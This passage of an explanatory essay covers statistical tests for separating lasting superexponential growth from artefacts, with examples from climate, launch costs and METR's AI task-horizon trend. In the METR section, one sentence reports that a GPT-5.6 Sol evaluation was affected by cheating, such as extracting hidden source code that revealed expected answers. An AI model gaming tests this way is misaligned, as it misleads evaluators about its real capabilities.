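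Early data points have unusual influence on curvature because they lie at one end of the record, and they are often the worst measured. If the first of the 20 measurements is three times too high and the others are accurate, the estimated curvature rises by 0.0036, which is above AIC's threshold of 0.0032. If the first measurement is three times too low, the error can cancel a real bend of the same size. Nordhaus's figures for early computing machines had errors of about this size. The obvious sign of such an error is a bend that disappears when the analyst drops one or two early points.

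The evidence for world output is weaker still. Hanson's figures for years before the last century or two come from population estimates, which Brad De Long converted into output by assuming a relation between income and population growth. For the period before 10,000 BC, Hanson replaced three speculative population estimates with two newer ones. One commenter on Garfinkel's essay, who favoured continuous growth, provisionally accepted that the data are too poor to show whether growth was already accelerating before the Industrial Revolution.

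Deflators, the price indices that remove inflation, can bend a trend too. An index that understates inflation by the same percentage every year changes the slope but leaves the line straight. A change of method partway through, such as a new quality adjustment, puts a kink in the line. The way statisticians combine goods can also shape the trend. In *Non-Exponential Growth Theory*, Horii builds a model in which a constant number of new goods appears each year and each goes through a typical product life cycle. Real GDP, calculated by the standard rules, then keeps growing at a positive rate in the long run, even though neither the quantity, quality nor variety of goods grows exponentially.

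Changes in measurement cause similar breaks. Grantham and colleagues note that American weather stations typically upgrade or replace their gauges every 25 years, which often shifts the readings. Foster and Rahmstorf attribute apparently fast warming before 1945, and slow warming after it, to ships' sea temperature readings that were probably too warm during the Second World War. In such cases the bend coincides with a documented change in method, so a forecaster should check how the measurements changed before looking for a cause in the technology.

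### The choice of metric

Whether a trend accelerates can depend on the units. Some changes of metric are harmless. Raising a quantity to a power p multiplies its logarithm by p:

log(yᵖ) = p · log y

Raising a metric to a power p keeps an exponential trend exponential. On a log scale, the line stays straight and its slope is multiplied by p. For example, if the side length of a display doubles every four years, its area doubles every two. A hyperbolic trend raised to a power also stays hyperbolic, with the same singularity date. Multiplying or dividing two exponentials gives another exponential, so performance per dollar follows an exponential if performance and price both do.

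Adding a constant to an exponential trend can make it look superexponential. Suppose a quantity grows as e^(0.2t), exactly 20% a year, and the instrument adds a fixed background of 10 units. Measured growth is then 1.8% a year at the start and 17% in year 20. This is again a mixture, in which one part has a growth rate of zero. Subtracting too large a baseline makes growth look very fast at first and slower later, which can mask an acceleration.

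Taking the logarithm or exponential of a measure changes the shape of its trend. If a rating grows linearly, e^rating grows exponentially, and if the rating grows exponentially, e^rating grows double exponentially. Expressing a measure as a percentage can also change the shape. If a machine's failure rate halves every two years, the number of tasks it completes per failure grows exponentially or faster, while its success rate rises ever more slowly towards 100% and seems to stall.

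No statistical test can decide which of these measures is right. *Discovering a Regularity* (2019), a study of small arms over 800 years, notes that research on exponential and superexponential trends generally assumes a performance measure in advance, but that some technologies have no agreed measure. The analyst then has to look for one. A claim of acceleration is stronger if it holds for several measures that people had reasons to use before anyone saw the trend, and weaker if it depends on one transformation.

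### What searching adds

AIC and BIC do not penalise the search for a model, so an analyst who tries enough alternatives will probably find a bend by chance. For example, a metric with a straight trend, independent noise and 20 points has about an 8% chance of showing a false upward bend under AIC. Among ten unrelated metrics of this kind, the chance that at least one shows a false bend is 56%.

A forecaster can also search over starting dates. Suppose she tries every starting year from 1 to 11, so that at least ten points remain, and reports a bend if AIC selects the quadratic for any of them. She will find one in roughly half of all straight series, instead of 16% with a single starting year. Although the fits share much of their data, their curvature estimates can be only weakly correlated. By the formula for the standard error of a curvature, the correlation between the estimate from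 the last ten points and the estimate from all 20 is about 0.18.

Trying several curved forms adds fewer false bends, because a quadratic, a hyperbola and a double exponential have nearly the same shape over the period the data cover. An analyst who finds a bend with one will usually find it with the others.

A break date appears in the fitted formula, so an analyst can count it as a parameter, but the usual AIC penalty may be too small. Nakajima and Ninomiya (2025), in *Akaike information criterion for segmented regression models*, rederived AIC for curves with breaks. They found that the date should add 6 to AIC if the curve jumps at the break, but only the usual 2 if the two pieces meet in a corner. In long records with independent noise and no break, a search over the middle 70% of the dates finds a false jump in more than a third of cases when the date adds 2, and in about 7% when it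 adds 6. Simulations in *Efficient penalty search for multiple changepoint problems* (2014) also showed that AIC detected many false breaks. BIC generally did much better, although it too sometimes found too many or too few.

Some analysts pick the most promising break date by eye, do not count it as a fitted parameter, and then test the change in slope as if they had known the date beforehand. A nominal 5% test then finds a break in nearly one in five series that have none. Foster and Rahmstorf write that the freedom to choose the date "alters significance testing dramatically". They and Beaulieu's team corrected for this by simulating many series without a break, searching each for its best date, and using the results to set a stricter threshold.

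A reader can find evidence of an analyst's search for a bend only if the bend disappears after a small change in the starting year or the metric, or if the analyst publishes the rejected attempts. An analyst who wants a straight trend can also search for one, by starting the record after an early slow period or splitting it until every piece looks straight.

Correcting for autocorrelation and the unknown date of a change also makes real changes harder to detect. In one of the temperature records, Beaulieu and colleagues estimated that warming was 53% faster after 2012 than before, but with these corrections it would have had to be more than twice as fast to count as significant. By their simulations, a 35% change in the warming rate around 2010 would become detectable only around 2035.

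## Tests that separate lasting acceleration from an artefact

An analyst who suspects a superexponential trend can rule out chance first, then a one-off acceleration, then other accelerating curves. Most of these tests need only the trend data, but determining whether the acceleration has a lasting cause requires evidence about how the technology improves.

### Testing a bend against chance

The simplest check is to estimate the curvature and the autocorrelation of the noise together, and to report an interval for the curvature. Suppose a quadratic fitted to the 20-point example gives a growth rate that rises by one percentage point a year. If the noise is independent, the 95% interval for that rise is 0.1 to 1.9 points. With an autocorrelation of 0.5, close to the 0.53 that Grantham and colleagues estimate for global temperature, the interval widens to −0.3 to 2.3, so the data are compatible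 with a constant growth rate.

An interval entirely above zero is evidence of a real bend, but the interval will usually be too narrow in a short record because the fitted curve absorbs some of the autocorrelation. The interval can be too narrow in a long record too. Vera-Valdés (2026), in *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends*, tested 56 years of monthly temperatures with standard errors that allowed for autocorrelation. His simulations showed that the main curvature estimate still had to lie 2.5 to 2.6 standard errors from zero, rather than the usual 1.96, to keep the false-alarm rate at 5%.

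The interval also ignores any search that led the analyst to this curve. A simulation can include the search:

1. Fit the best exponential to the real data, together with a model of the noise.
2. Generate 10,000 artificial series from it, with the same dates and no acceleration. If the real series contains only records, generate every machine tested each year and keep those that beat all earlier ones.
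3. Repeat on each artificial series everything the analyst did to the real one, including the starting years, break dates and functional forms that she tried and dropped.
4. Count how often a superexponential curve wins by at least the margin it had in the real data.

If such a bend appears in 100 of the 10,000 straight-trend series, or 1% of them, chance is a poor explanation. If it appears in 3,000, the bend is very weak evidence of acceleration. The count depends heavily on the noise model chosen in step 1, since false upward bends are about four times as common in random walks with drift as under independent noise. An analyst can rarely tell from 20 points which noise model is right, so a careful one runs the simulation under both and reports the higher figure. The simulation leaves out any attempts that she has forgotten or that other analysts made and never published.

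Vera-Valdés corrected for a search of this kind. He repeated his test for 432 periods, starting in 1970 and ending in successive months up to 2025. Without a correction, three of his five temperature datasets first showed a significant acceleration in periods ending between March 2016 and December 2017. He then simulated temperatures with a constant warming rate, flipping the signs of the residuals in random ten-month blocks to preserve their short-term correlation, and recorded the largest test statistic across all the periods. By this stricter standard, the same three datasets first showed a significant acceleration in periods ending between July 2023 and July 2024, and the other two never did.

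### Testing for a break at an unknown date

If chance is unlikely to explain the apparent acceleration, the next explanation to test is a single change in the growth rate. An analyst who knows the date of the change in advance can use a Chow test, which compares the fit of one line with the fit of separate lines before and after that date. *Testing and Estimating Structural Breaks in Time Series and Panel Data* (2021) recommends the test for known dates but notes that in practice the date is usually unknown.

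An ordinary likelihood-ratio test is invalid when the analyst has searched the data for the break date. The test compares twice the rise in log-likelihood with a chi-squared distribution. That comparison is valid only if every parameter has a definite meaning when the simpler model is true. If the growth rate never changed, the break date has no meaning, because every date gives the same straight line. The analyst therefore judges the largest of many chance improvements as if only one date had been tried.

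Andrews (1993), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, worked out how to judge the largest test statistic found across all permitted break dates. This supremum test compares that maximum with the distribution that such maxima have when there is no break. For a change in one average, with a search over the middle 70% of the record, the 5% threshold rises from 3.8 to about 8.7.

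Suppose a technology's doubling time falls from four years to two halfway through a record of 20 yearly changes, and the shocks are permanent with a typical size of 0.15. The average yearly change rises by 0.17 log units, or 2.6 standard errors, which gives a test statistic of about 6.7. That is significant if the analyst knew the date of the change beforehand, but not if she searched the data for it. A doubling of the growth rate can therefore go undetected in a record of this length.

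A technology's growth rate can change more than once. Growth in computing sped up in the 1940s, slowed in the 1970s and recovered in the 1980s. Casini and Perron (2018), in *Structural Breaks in Time Series*, warn that a test for one break can easily miss a pair of breaks if growth returns to its earlier rate. Bai and Perron's double-maximum test handles this case by comparing no breaks with any number up to a limit, commonly five. If it detects any, the analyst then tests whether each additional break improves the fit enough to keep. Casini and Perron recommend this order because testing for breaks one at a time, starting from zero, often stops too early. In the simulations they cite, the two-step approach estimated the number of breaks better than information criteria did.

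Most of these tests exclude dates near the ends of the record. With 20 years of data and the common exclusion of 15% at each end, they cannot detect a break in the last three years. The standard thresholds also assume that shocks fade. Casini and Perron report that strongly autocorrelated noise can cause too many false alarms, and suggest using a bootstrap, which sets the threshold from simulated data instead of a published table.

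Perron and Yabu offer another solution for trends. They estimate the autocorrelation and, if it is close enough to 1 (above about 0.78 with 20 points), set it to 1, which treats the series as a random walk. They then remove the estimated autocorrelation from the data and test for a break. The threshold for detecting a break is nearly the same whether shocks fade or are permanent, at least in long records.

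Rejecting constant growth still does not show that the change was one-off. Vera-Valdés proves that if growth accelerates smoothly, a break test on a long enough record will also find a break, although nothing happened on that date. Adding data can help distinguish the two cases. The estimated date of a real break should stay roughly the same, whereas if the true trend is quadratic, the best-fitting corner lies in the middle of the record and moves about six months later with each extra year of data.

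A more direct test looks for further curvature after the break, which appears only if the acceleration continues. In the 20-point example, a break in the middle leaves ten points for this test. Even with independent noise of known size, the growth rate would have to rise by about seven percentage points every year for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the curvature, and hardly any technology accelerates that fast for a decade.

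### Launch costs after 2010

In *From Sputnik to Starship*, Alessio Terzi and Francesco Nicoli apply a supremum test to data on 4,405 rocket launches from 1960 to 2025. The average cost of sending a kilogram to low Earth orbit fell from $87,023 to $3,868, in 2024 dollars. They test whether the relation between cost and cumulative payload changed, and find a break in 2010, with a reported p-value of 0.000. SpaceX introduced its Falcon 9 rocket that year, which gives the break a plausible cause from outside the data.

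The p-value probably overstates the evidence for a break. Terzi and Nicoli could not reject the hypothesis that shocks to launch costs are permanent. They consider their regression safe because cumulative payload follows a steady trend, and their estimates of the learning rate did not change when they corrected for autocorrelation. But if costs also deviate permanently from the experience curve, the usual threshold for a break is too low. *Predictability Tests Robust against Parameter Instability* (2023) shows that Andrews's distribution also fails when the explanatory variable is highly persistent.

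Terzi and Nicoli's central forecast extends the faster learning rate since 2010 and assumes that payload keeps growing at 13.3% a year. Launch cost then falls to $1,600 per kilogram in 2030 and $300 in 2040, a decline of about 16% a year. If cost instead fell at its 1960–2025 average of about 4.7% a year, it would be about $1,900 per kilogram in 2040, roughly six times as high. The faster learning rate is based on only about as many years of data as the forecast covers.

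Terzi and Nicoli also divided the fall in average cost into savings within families of rockets and savings from moving payload to cheaper families. Since 1995, the shift to cheaper families has contributed more. Within a family, the cost falls by only about 6% with each doubling of the family's cumulative payload, compared with 21% for the industry. SpaceX already launches about three-quarters of all payload, so moving more of it to Falcon 9 cannot lower the average much further. The acceleration therefore looks like a one-off, and a similar gain would require another, much cheaper rocket. SpaceX's Starship could be one, with an estimated initial cost of about $1,000 per kilogram, but then the forecast depends more on Starship's success than on the fitted curve.

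Terzi and Nicoli nevertheless regard their forecasts as conservative. When they fitted the experience curve to data up to 2015 and forecast the next ten years, it tended to overestimate costs. An analyst in 2015 could hardly have corrected for the break. Supremum tests commonly exclude break dates in the last 15% of the sample, so with yearly data 2010 would not have been eligible until the data reached 2019.

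### Tests for explosive growth

Economists have developed another set of tests to detect bubbles in asset prices. Skrobotov (2022), in *Testing for explosive bubbles*, reviews them. In simplified form, they fit the equation

y_t = μ + ρ · y_(t−1) + shock

If ρ is 1, this is a random walk with drift. If ρ is greater than 1, each increase makes the next one larger on average, and growth is explosive. A bubble may last for only part of the record, so Phillips, Shi and Yu calculate the test statistic for every stretch of data above a minimum length and take the largest value.

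For technology trends, y must be the logarithm of performance. If y were performance itself, an ordinary exponential with a two-year doubling time would have a ρ of 1.41 and count as explosive. When y is the logarithm, a ρ of 1.05 means that the growth rate rises by 5% a year, as in the double exponential.

The test usually assumes that any steady drift is small compared with the accumulated shocks. This is reasonable for share prices but not for most technologies. A technology that doubles every two years rises by 6.9 log units in 20 years, while permanent yearly shocks of 0.15 typically add up to about 0.7. Phillips, Shi and Yu compared how the test behaves under different assumptions about drift in *Specification sensitivity in right-tailed unit root testing for explosive behaviour*. Skrobotov reports their advice to check the result against the thresholds for both weak and strong drift.

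A more serious problem is that a one-off acceleration can look explosive. *Fixed and Recursive Right-Tailed Dickey–Fuller Tests in the Presence of a Break* (Sollis, 2016) shows that a break in the drift of a random walk can make these tests find explosive growth where there is none. After such a break, a technology performs better and improves faster than before. Because the faster growth occurs at higher levels, the regression estimates a ρ above 1, even though growth is steady on either side of the break. An analyst therefore has to allow for a break before using an explosive-growth test as evidence of continuing acceleration.

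Autocorrelation causes false alarms here too. *Understanding the explosive trend in EU ETS prices* (2019), a study of European carbon prices, therefore also uses a bootstrap, which somewhat reduces the test's power to detect real explosions. According to *Time-Transformed Test for the Explosive Bubbles under Non-stationary Volatility* (2020), the correct threshold also depends on how the size of the shocks changes over time. For a 20-point record, Phillips, Shi and Yu's rule gives a minimum window length of about eight observations, far too few to estimate ρ, autocorrelation and changing volatility together.

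### A contest between the surviving curves

If several accelerating curves remain, the analyst can compare them in a rolling-origin hindcast. The comparison should include a piecewise exponential and a random walk with drift. Otherwise, a hyperbola might score best only because the other curves were worse.

A leave-future-out score suits the comparison between the line and the quadratic because it takes their error bands into account. In the 20-point example, with curvature at AIC's threshold, the quadratic's central forecast for year 30 is three times the line's. The quadratic's 95% band extends by a factor of 5.5 above and below its central forecast, compared with 2.1 for the line.

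- If the actual value equals the line's central forecast, the line gave it about 5 times the density that the quadratic did.
- If it equals the quadratic's central forecast, the quadratic gave it 30 times the density that the line did.
- If it falls midway between them on the logarithmic scale, the two densities are almost the same.

If acceleration is continuing, a superexponential curve should forecast more accurately than competing curves from many starting points, and its advantage should grow at longer horizons. After a one-off acceleration, it may forecast more accurately for a few years, then less accurately once growth stops speeding up. Better forecasts in the years just after growth speeds up are therefore weak evidence of lasting acceleration. As in any hindcast, overlapping forecasts leave few independent tests at long horizons.

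Even a long record may not show which form a trend takes. Vera-Valdés compared a quadratic, whose warming rate rises steadily, with a curve based on t · log t, whose warming rate rises ever more slowly. The quadratic had the better BIC by 8 to 22 points in the five datasets, which is strong evidence by the usual standards. But when he extended both curves, their 95% bands overlapped at every date up to 2050.

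### How long to wait for an answer

An analyst can calculate in advance when new data should distinguish lasting acceleration from an artefact. In the 20-point example, if the curvature is just large enough for AIC to prefer the quadratic, the gap between the line and the quadratic reaches twice the typical noise a little after year 25, about five years after the data end.

If one of the two fitted curves were exactly right and the noise were independent, that curve would have the higher total likelihood over five new measurements 94% of the time. But fitted curves are never exactly right, and the quadratic's curvature is especially uncertain. The quadratic's full 95% band contains the line's forecast at every future date, because the forecast uncertainty from its curvature grows with the horizon as fast as the gap between the two forecasts. An analyst who wants to know whether the trend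 bends at all has to refit the curve as data arrive.

The table shows how many yearly measurements are needed for an 80% chance of detecting the bend at the 5% significance level, assuming that the analyst knows the properties of the noise. The true curvature in these calculations equals AIC's threshold, which means that the growth rate rises by 0.64 percentage points every year.

| Noise | Measurements needed | Years to wait after year 20 |
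|---|---|---|
| Independent, typical size 0.3 | 27 | 7 |
| Autocorrelation of 0.5, typical size 0.3 | 32 | 12 |
| Random walk with drift, yearly shocks of 0.15 | 39 | 19 |

Telling a one-off acceleration from a continuing one can take longer still. Suppose again that the doubling time falls from four years to two in the middle of the 20-year record and then stays at two, with independent noise of 0.3. In year 20, the curve with a corner fits better than the best quadratic by only 0.4 log-likelihood units. When both curves are refitted with new data, the advantage grows to 1.2 units in year 25, 2.7 in year 30 and 4.7 in year 35. After a penalty for the break date, only the advantage in year 35 would be convincing, 15 years after the original record ended.

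Haigh, Wahl and colleagues (2014), in *Timescales for detecting a significant acceleration in sea level rise*, made a similar calculation for 12 sea-level records. They extended each record from 2010 to 2100 along four projections, ending in rises of 0.5 to 2 metres, and added 10,000 sets of simulated noise that matched its past variability. They expected a quadratic fit to show acceleration at individual tide gauges consistently in the 2020s under the two higher projections, but possibly not until the 2030s under the two lower ones.

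How soon acceleration could be detected depended heavily on the test. Some researchers had compared the latest ten-year rate of rise with earlier ten-year rates, found nothing unusual and concluded that there was no acceleration. Haigh and colleagues calculated that, on the half-metre projection, this method was unlikely to find an unprecedented rate in any of the 12 records before 2100. Rates calculated over 30 to 40 years gave the earliest detection. Failing to find acceleration is therefore evidence against it only if the test would probably have detected it by then.

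The wait is shorter if the analyst can explain some of the noise. With the quadratic or the t · log t curve, Vera-Valdés's corrected tests detected acceleration only when he adjusted for El Niño and solar activity. In technology data, an analyst might adjust for the price of raw materials or a factory closure. She should choose the adjustments before seeing whether they produce a bend, since each one gives her another way to search for one.

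Waiting for more data does not always bring a stable answer. *Current Trends in the Analysis of Canadian Productivity Growth* found that conclusions about a slowdown after 1990 varied considerably from year to year, as statisticians revised the data and added new years. An analyst who reports the first significant result may therefore have to withdraw it a year later.

### Evidence of a lasting cause

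No test on a single series can show that an acceleration will last, because the same past data are consistent with many futures. The analyst therefore has to measure the process that supposedly keeps raising the growth rate.

If progress makes further research more productive, this should show up in the relation between research effort and results. Sandberg's growth equation can be extended to include the number of researchers, R:

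growth rate of X = g · Rᵃ · X^(φ−1)

Here X is the level of technology, and a is how strongly additional researchers affect progress. If φ is above 1, progress speeds up even with a constant number of researchers. If φ is below 1, progress slows unless that number keeps growing.

Suppose growth accelerates from 20% to 40% a year while the technology becomes 50 times better and the number of researchers quadruples. If twice as many researchers produce twice the progress (a = 1), hiring alone should have quadrupled growth, but growth only doubled. The implied φ is 0.82, so the acceleration came from hiring and would fade once hiring stopped. If the number of researchers had stayed constant, the implied φ would be 1.18 and the acceleration would reflect real feedback.

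The result depends on a, which is hard to measure. Researchers may duplicate one another's work, so that quadrupling their number only doubles progress (a = 0.5). In that case, the same history gives φ = 1, and growth would stay at 40% with a constant workforce. An analyst who claims lasting feedback should show that φ stays above 1 for every plausible value of a.

The population hyperbola shows why analysts should check each step in the mechanism behind a curve. In 1960 the population totals still fitted the hyperbola, but the mechanism's assumption of constant income per person was visibly failing, since incomes in industrial countries had been rising for generations.

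Acceleration also can't last if the technology is close to a limit. If a physical limit lies 100 times above the current level, only 6.6 doublings are left. If each doubling takes two years, the technology reaches the limit in about 13 years. If the first takes two years and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, it reaches the limit in about 10 years. The limit used in this test should come from physics or from the cost of unavoidable inputs, not from an assumed floor like the ones in the solar projections.

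Similar accelerations in independent series strengthen the case for a lasting acceleration. AIC wrongly selects an upward bend in 8% of straight series with independent noise, so it would do this for all of three unrelated series only about once in 2,000 cases. This figure applies only if the series share no data or shocks and the analyst reports every series she examined. The five temperature datasets describe the same planet, so agreement among them would do little to rule out chance variations in the climate, though it would help check how each group processed its measurements. The acceleration should also hold up under other reasonable metrics.

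Finally, the analyst can publish a dated forecast before the outcome is known. It should specify the data source, the metric, the error band, the scoring rule and the constant-growth forecast it has to beat. If the forecast fails, this curve was wrong, but another superexponential with a later singularity date may still fit.

### What each explanation predicts

The table summarises the results that each explanation would normally produce. The last column applies to a record of 20 yearly measurements.

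| Test | Chance | One-off acceleration | Continuing acceleration | Are 20 points enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature interval with autocorrelated noise | Usually includes zero | Above zero if the record is long enough, then shrinks towards zero | Above zero, and stays there | Only for strong bends |
| Simulation from the best exponential | Straight series often bend as much | Straight series rarely bend as much | Straight series rarely bend as much | Yes, but the noise model is uncertain |
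| Break test with unknown date | Usually no break | A break whose date stays put | A break whose date moves later | Only for large changes |
| Curvature after the break | None | None | Growth rate still rising | No |
| Explosive-growth test | ρ not clearly above 1 | ρ can falsely exceed 1 | ρ above 1 | No |
| Contest on later data | Constant growth usually wins | Superexponential may win briefly, then loses | Superexponential keeps winning, by more at long horizons | Only at short horizons |
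| Waiting for new data | The bend fades | Growth stays at its new rate | Growth keeps speeding up | No: often 7 to 19 more years |
| Measuring the feedback | No change to explain | A cause that acts once | Progress keeps raising the growth rate | Only with data on research and costs |
| Independent series and other metrics | No consistent bend | Breaks where the same cause applies | Acceleration wherever the feedback operates | Only with other series |
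| Forecast published in advance | Constant growth does better | Forecast from the new steady rate does better | Superexponential does better | Yes, but the result comes years later |

With 20 points, an analyst can sometimes rule out chance if the bend is strong and the shocks are not permanent. She cannot reliably tell a one-off acceleration from a continuing one, because that depends on the curvature after the break. To distinguish them, she needs evidence about the cause or more years of data.

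## AI capability trends as a current test

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, estimates how long a task each leading AI system can complete and plots the estimates against release dates. The resulting trend is one of the most closely watched in AI, but it has fewer than 20 data points. On a logarithmic chart, the points lie near a straight line that seems to steepen around 2024. Analysts have fitted several curves to the points, and the forecasts range from a ceiling on task length of under four hours to century-long tasks by about 2030.

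### From test results to a trend

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure, which they call the 50% task-completion time horizon. It is the length of task, in the time a skilled person needs, that an AI system completes half the time. METR calculates the trend in four steps:

1. Software engineers and other specialists attempt each task against the clock. The task's length, t, is the geometric mean of the successful times. If there is no usable time, an expert estimates it.
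2. Each AI system attempts each task several times, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure.
3. For each system, METR fits a logistic curve that relates the probability of success to the length of the task.
4. METR then fits a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons against release dates. The slope gives the doubling time.

The curve in step 3 is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

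Here h is the 50% horizon, since the probability is one half when t equals h, and β measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h · (1/4)^(1/β). For example, it is about 1.2 hours when h = 12 hours and β = 0.6. A 12-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long a system can work alone. AI systems usually finish these tasks much faster than people do.

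Step 4 treats every horizon as exact, although the uncertainty is large. METR estimated a horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, with a 95% interval from 170 to 729 minutes. The trend line also uses only systems that led the field when they came out, so its data form a record series.

A system's estimated time horizon can fall when its performance improves. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, Barry (2026) altered the results of Claude Opus 4.6 so that it succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, and its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Without the failures on easy tasks, the best-fitting curve was steeper and fell to 50% success at a shorter task length.

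### How the start date changes the trend

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and noted that growth might have sped up since 2024. In January 2026, METR enlarged its test suite from 170 tasks to 228 and recalculated the trend. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives these doubling times:

| Systems released since | Old suite | New suite |
|---|---|---|
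| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (old estimates for the three earliest systems) |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

If the trend were exponential, the three rows would differ only by noise. Extrapolated to three years after Claude Opus 4.5, the 2019 rate gives a horizon of about a month and a half of full-time work, the 2023 rate gives ten and a half months, and the 2024 rate gives 14 years.

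Part of the steepening comes from the choice of tasks. On the new suite, METR's estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. These revisions make the line steeper, although the systems themselves have not changed. METR thinks the new suite is better but probably has a slightly different mix of task difficulty.

The longest tasks are also the worst measured. METR had human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. In METR's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026), Thomas Kwa relays his colleague Tom Cunningham's warning that systematic errors in estimated task lengths could lead METR to misjudge the acceleration in 2025. Barry's rough correction for noisy task lengths lowers leading systems' horizons by about 30%, but he cannot rule out a reduction anywhere from 0% to 60%.

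Measurement error could account for most of the apparent acceleration since 2023, but only at the extreme end of Barry's range. Between the first GPT-4, in March 2023, and Claude Opus 4.5, the measured horizon rose from 3.5 to 320 minutes, doubling every 151 days. If Opus 4.5's true horizon is 30% lower than measured, the doubling time is 164 days. If it is 60% lower, the doubling time is 190 days, nearly the long-run rate.

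### Newer measurements and the end of the scale

Claude Opus 4.6 came out about two and a half months after Claude Opus 4.5. The three rates on the new suite gave forecasts of about 7, 8 and 9.6 hours for its horizon. The measured value was 12 hours, but it dropped to 7.2 when Barry left out the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the suite. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. Barry suspects that the system is simply very good at a few optimisation tasks in the public set. The result favours the fastest rate if the public tasks are included and the slowest if they are left out.

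The suite then ran out of sufficiently hard tasks. In May 2026, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at at least 16 hours, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* now carries a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. A month later, METR's *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) reported that the OpenAI system's result depended heavily on how METR treated cheating, such as extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

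METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but AI systems do worse at tasks that require judgement. When METR asked AI systems to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Steady exponential growth on the longer tasks would be evidence against an early plateau, but not for work whose quality is hard to check automatically.

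### Four curves for the same past

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) fits the task results and the trend together instead of in two stages. Like models used for school examinations, its model gives each AI system an ability and each task a difficulty. Tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. Moss tried four curves for how ability changes over time: a line (exponential growth in the horizon), a quadratic, a power law that can bend either way, and an S-curve.

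The curves' leave-one-out scores differed by at most about 6 points, which Moss treats as a tie. A difference of 6 in log-likelihood equals 12 in AIC, which Burnham and Anderson's rule of thumb would count as decisive, but the results are not independent. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found that a system's repeated attempts at a task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. The scores also do not test forecasts, because when one of a system's results is withheld, its other results stay in the data.

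The forecasts differ much more than the scores do. The table gives Moss's average dates and 95% intervals for two thresholds. He links the second, 125 years, to the AI Futures Project's forecast of an automated coder.

| Trend in ability | Horizon of one month | Horizon of 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Line | Sept 2028 (Mar 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – Oct 2033) |
| Power law | Jan 2028 (May 2027 – Jan 2029) | June 2030 (Dec 2028 – Jan 2033) |
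| Quadratic | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027 – Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (July 2028 – Mar 2032) |
| S-curve | Almost never | Almost never |

The dates for the first three curves look fairly close only because growth is so fast. On Moss's line, the horizon doubles every 4.3 months. In December 2029, when the quadratic reaches a horizon of 125 years, the line reaches only about ten months. But the intervals overlap, so a horizon of 125 years in late 2031 would be compatible with either curve.

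Moss also fitted a curve with a singularity date. His estimate of it barely differed from his prior, so the data contained almost no information about the date.

In the comments, a METR researcher objected that Moss had left out older systems going back to GPT-2 in 2019. The researcher guessed that a line and a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole record best. Moss added the older systems, and the scores then differed by only about 3 points. But the longer record has a visible kink that a single smooth curve does not fit well. Moss thought a line with a corner around the release of OpenAI's o1 in late 2024 would look better than a plain line, but he did not fit one.

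His comparison therefore omits the curve that a one-off acceleration would produce. His power-law fit rules out slowing growth, which is some evidence of a real acceleration, whether one-off or continuing, but it gives no reason to prefer the quadratic's forecast for 2030.

### A sigmoid and its ceiling

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) reached the opposite conclusion from METR's data in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*. They fitted a logistic curve (sigmoid) to the horizons of 15 record-setting systems on the old suite. Its mean squared error was 27 squared minutes, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. The curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months before they published in February 2026.

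A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. On the old suite, METR's measurements closest to that point were 94 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, and 109 minutes for xAI's Grok 4, released in July. Doubling these gives an implied ceiling of roughly 3.1 to 3.6 hours.

Later systems soon exceeded the ceiling. Claude Opus 4.5 had already scored 289 minutes on the same, older suite in December 2025, but its 95% interval started at 110 minutes, so that result alone did not refute the ceiling. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored 12 hours, and Claude Mythos Preview scored at least 16. METR measured both on the new suite, which tends to give higher values for recent systems, but the largest increase in its comparison of the two suites was 55%. Raising the ceiling by 55% would put it at 5.6 hours, still below the 7.2 hours that Claude Opus 4.6 scored on private tasks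 alone.

The sigmoid's apparent advantage depended on measuring errors in minutes. An error of 20% on GPT-4's 5.4 minutes is about one minute, and adds about 1 to the sum of squares. The same percentage error on the 173 minutes of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the newest system in the data, adds about 1,200. A curve that minimises squared error in minutes therefore follows the last few points closely and is barely affected by the first few years. METR fitted its exponential to logarithms, which give equal weight to equal percentage errors. Measured in minutes, the exponential's total squared error over the 15 systems was about 5,100, which a single miss of 71 minutes at the newest point would be enough to produce.

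A parsimony penalty would not have exposed the problem. If the two errors came from ordinary regressions with constant noise in minutes, the sigmoid's AIC would be about 36 units lower, even with the penalty for its third parameter. But the two scores would not be comparable, because METR fitted its curve to logarithms. Constant noise in minutes is also implausible for horizons that range from seconds to hours.

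Ge and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They call the comparison unfair because the curves minimise different errors, and they note that all their fits are in-sample. They consider continued exponential growth plausible and say they want to show how fragile such forecasts are, not to offer a rigorous forecast. METR likewise warns that a sigmoid's ceiling is very uncertain until growth visibly slows.

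Their paper contains a second model that these measurements do not refute. It splits a system's horizon into base capability b and reasoning capability r, each of which follows an S-curve:

h = γ₁ · b · (1 + γ₂ · r)

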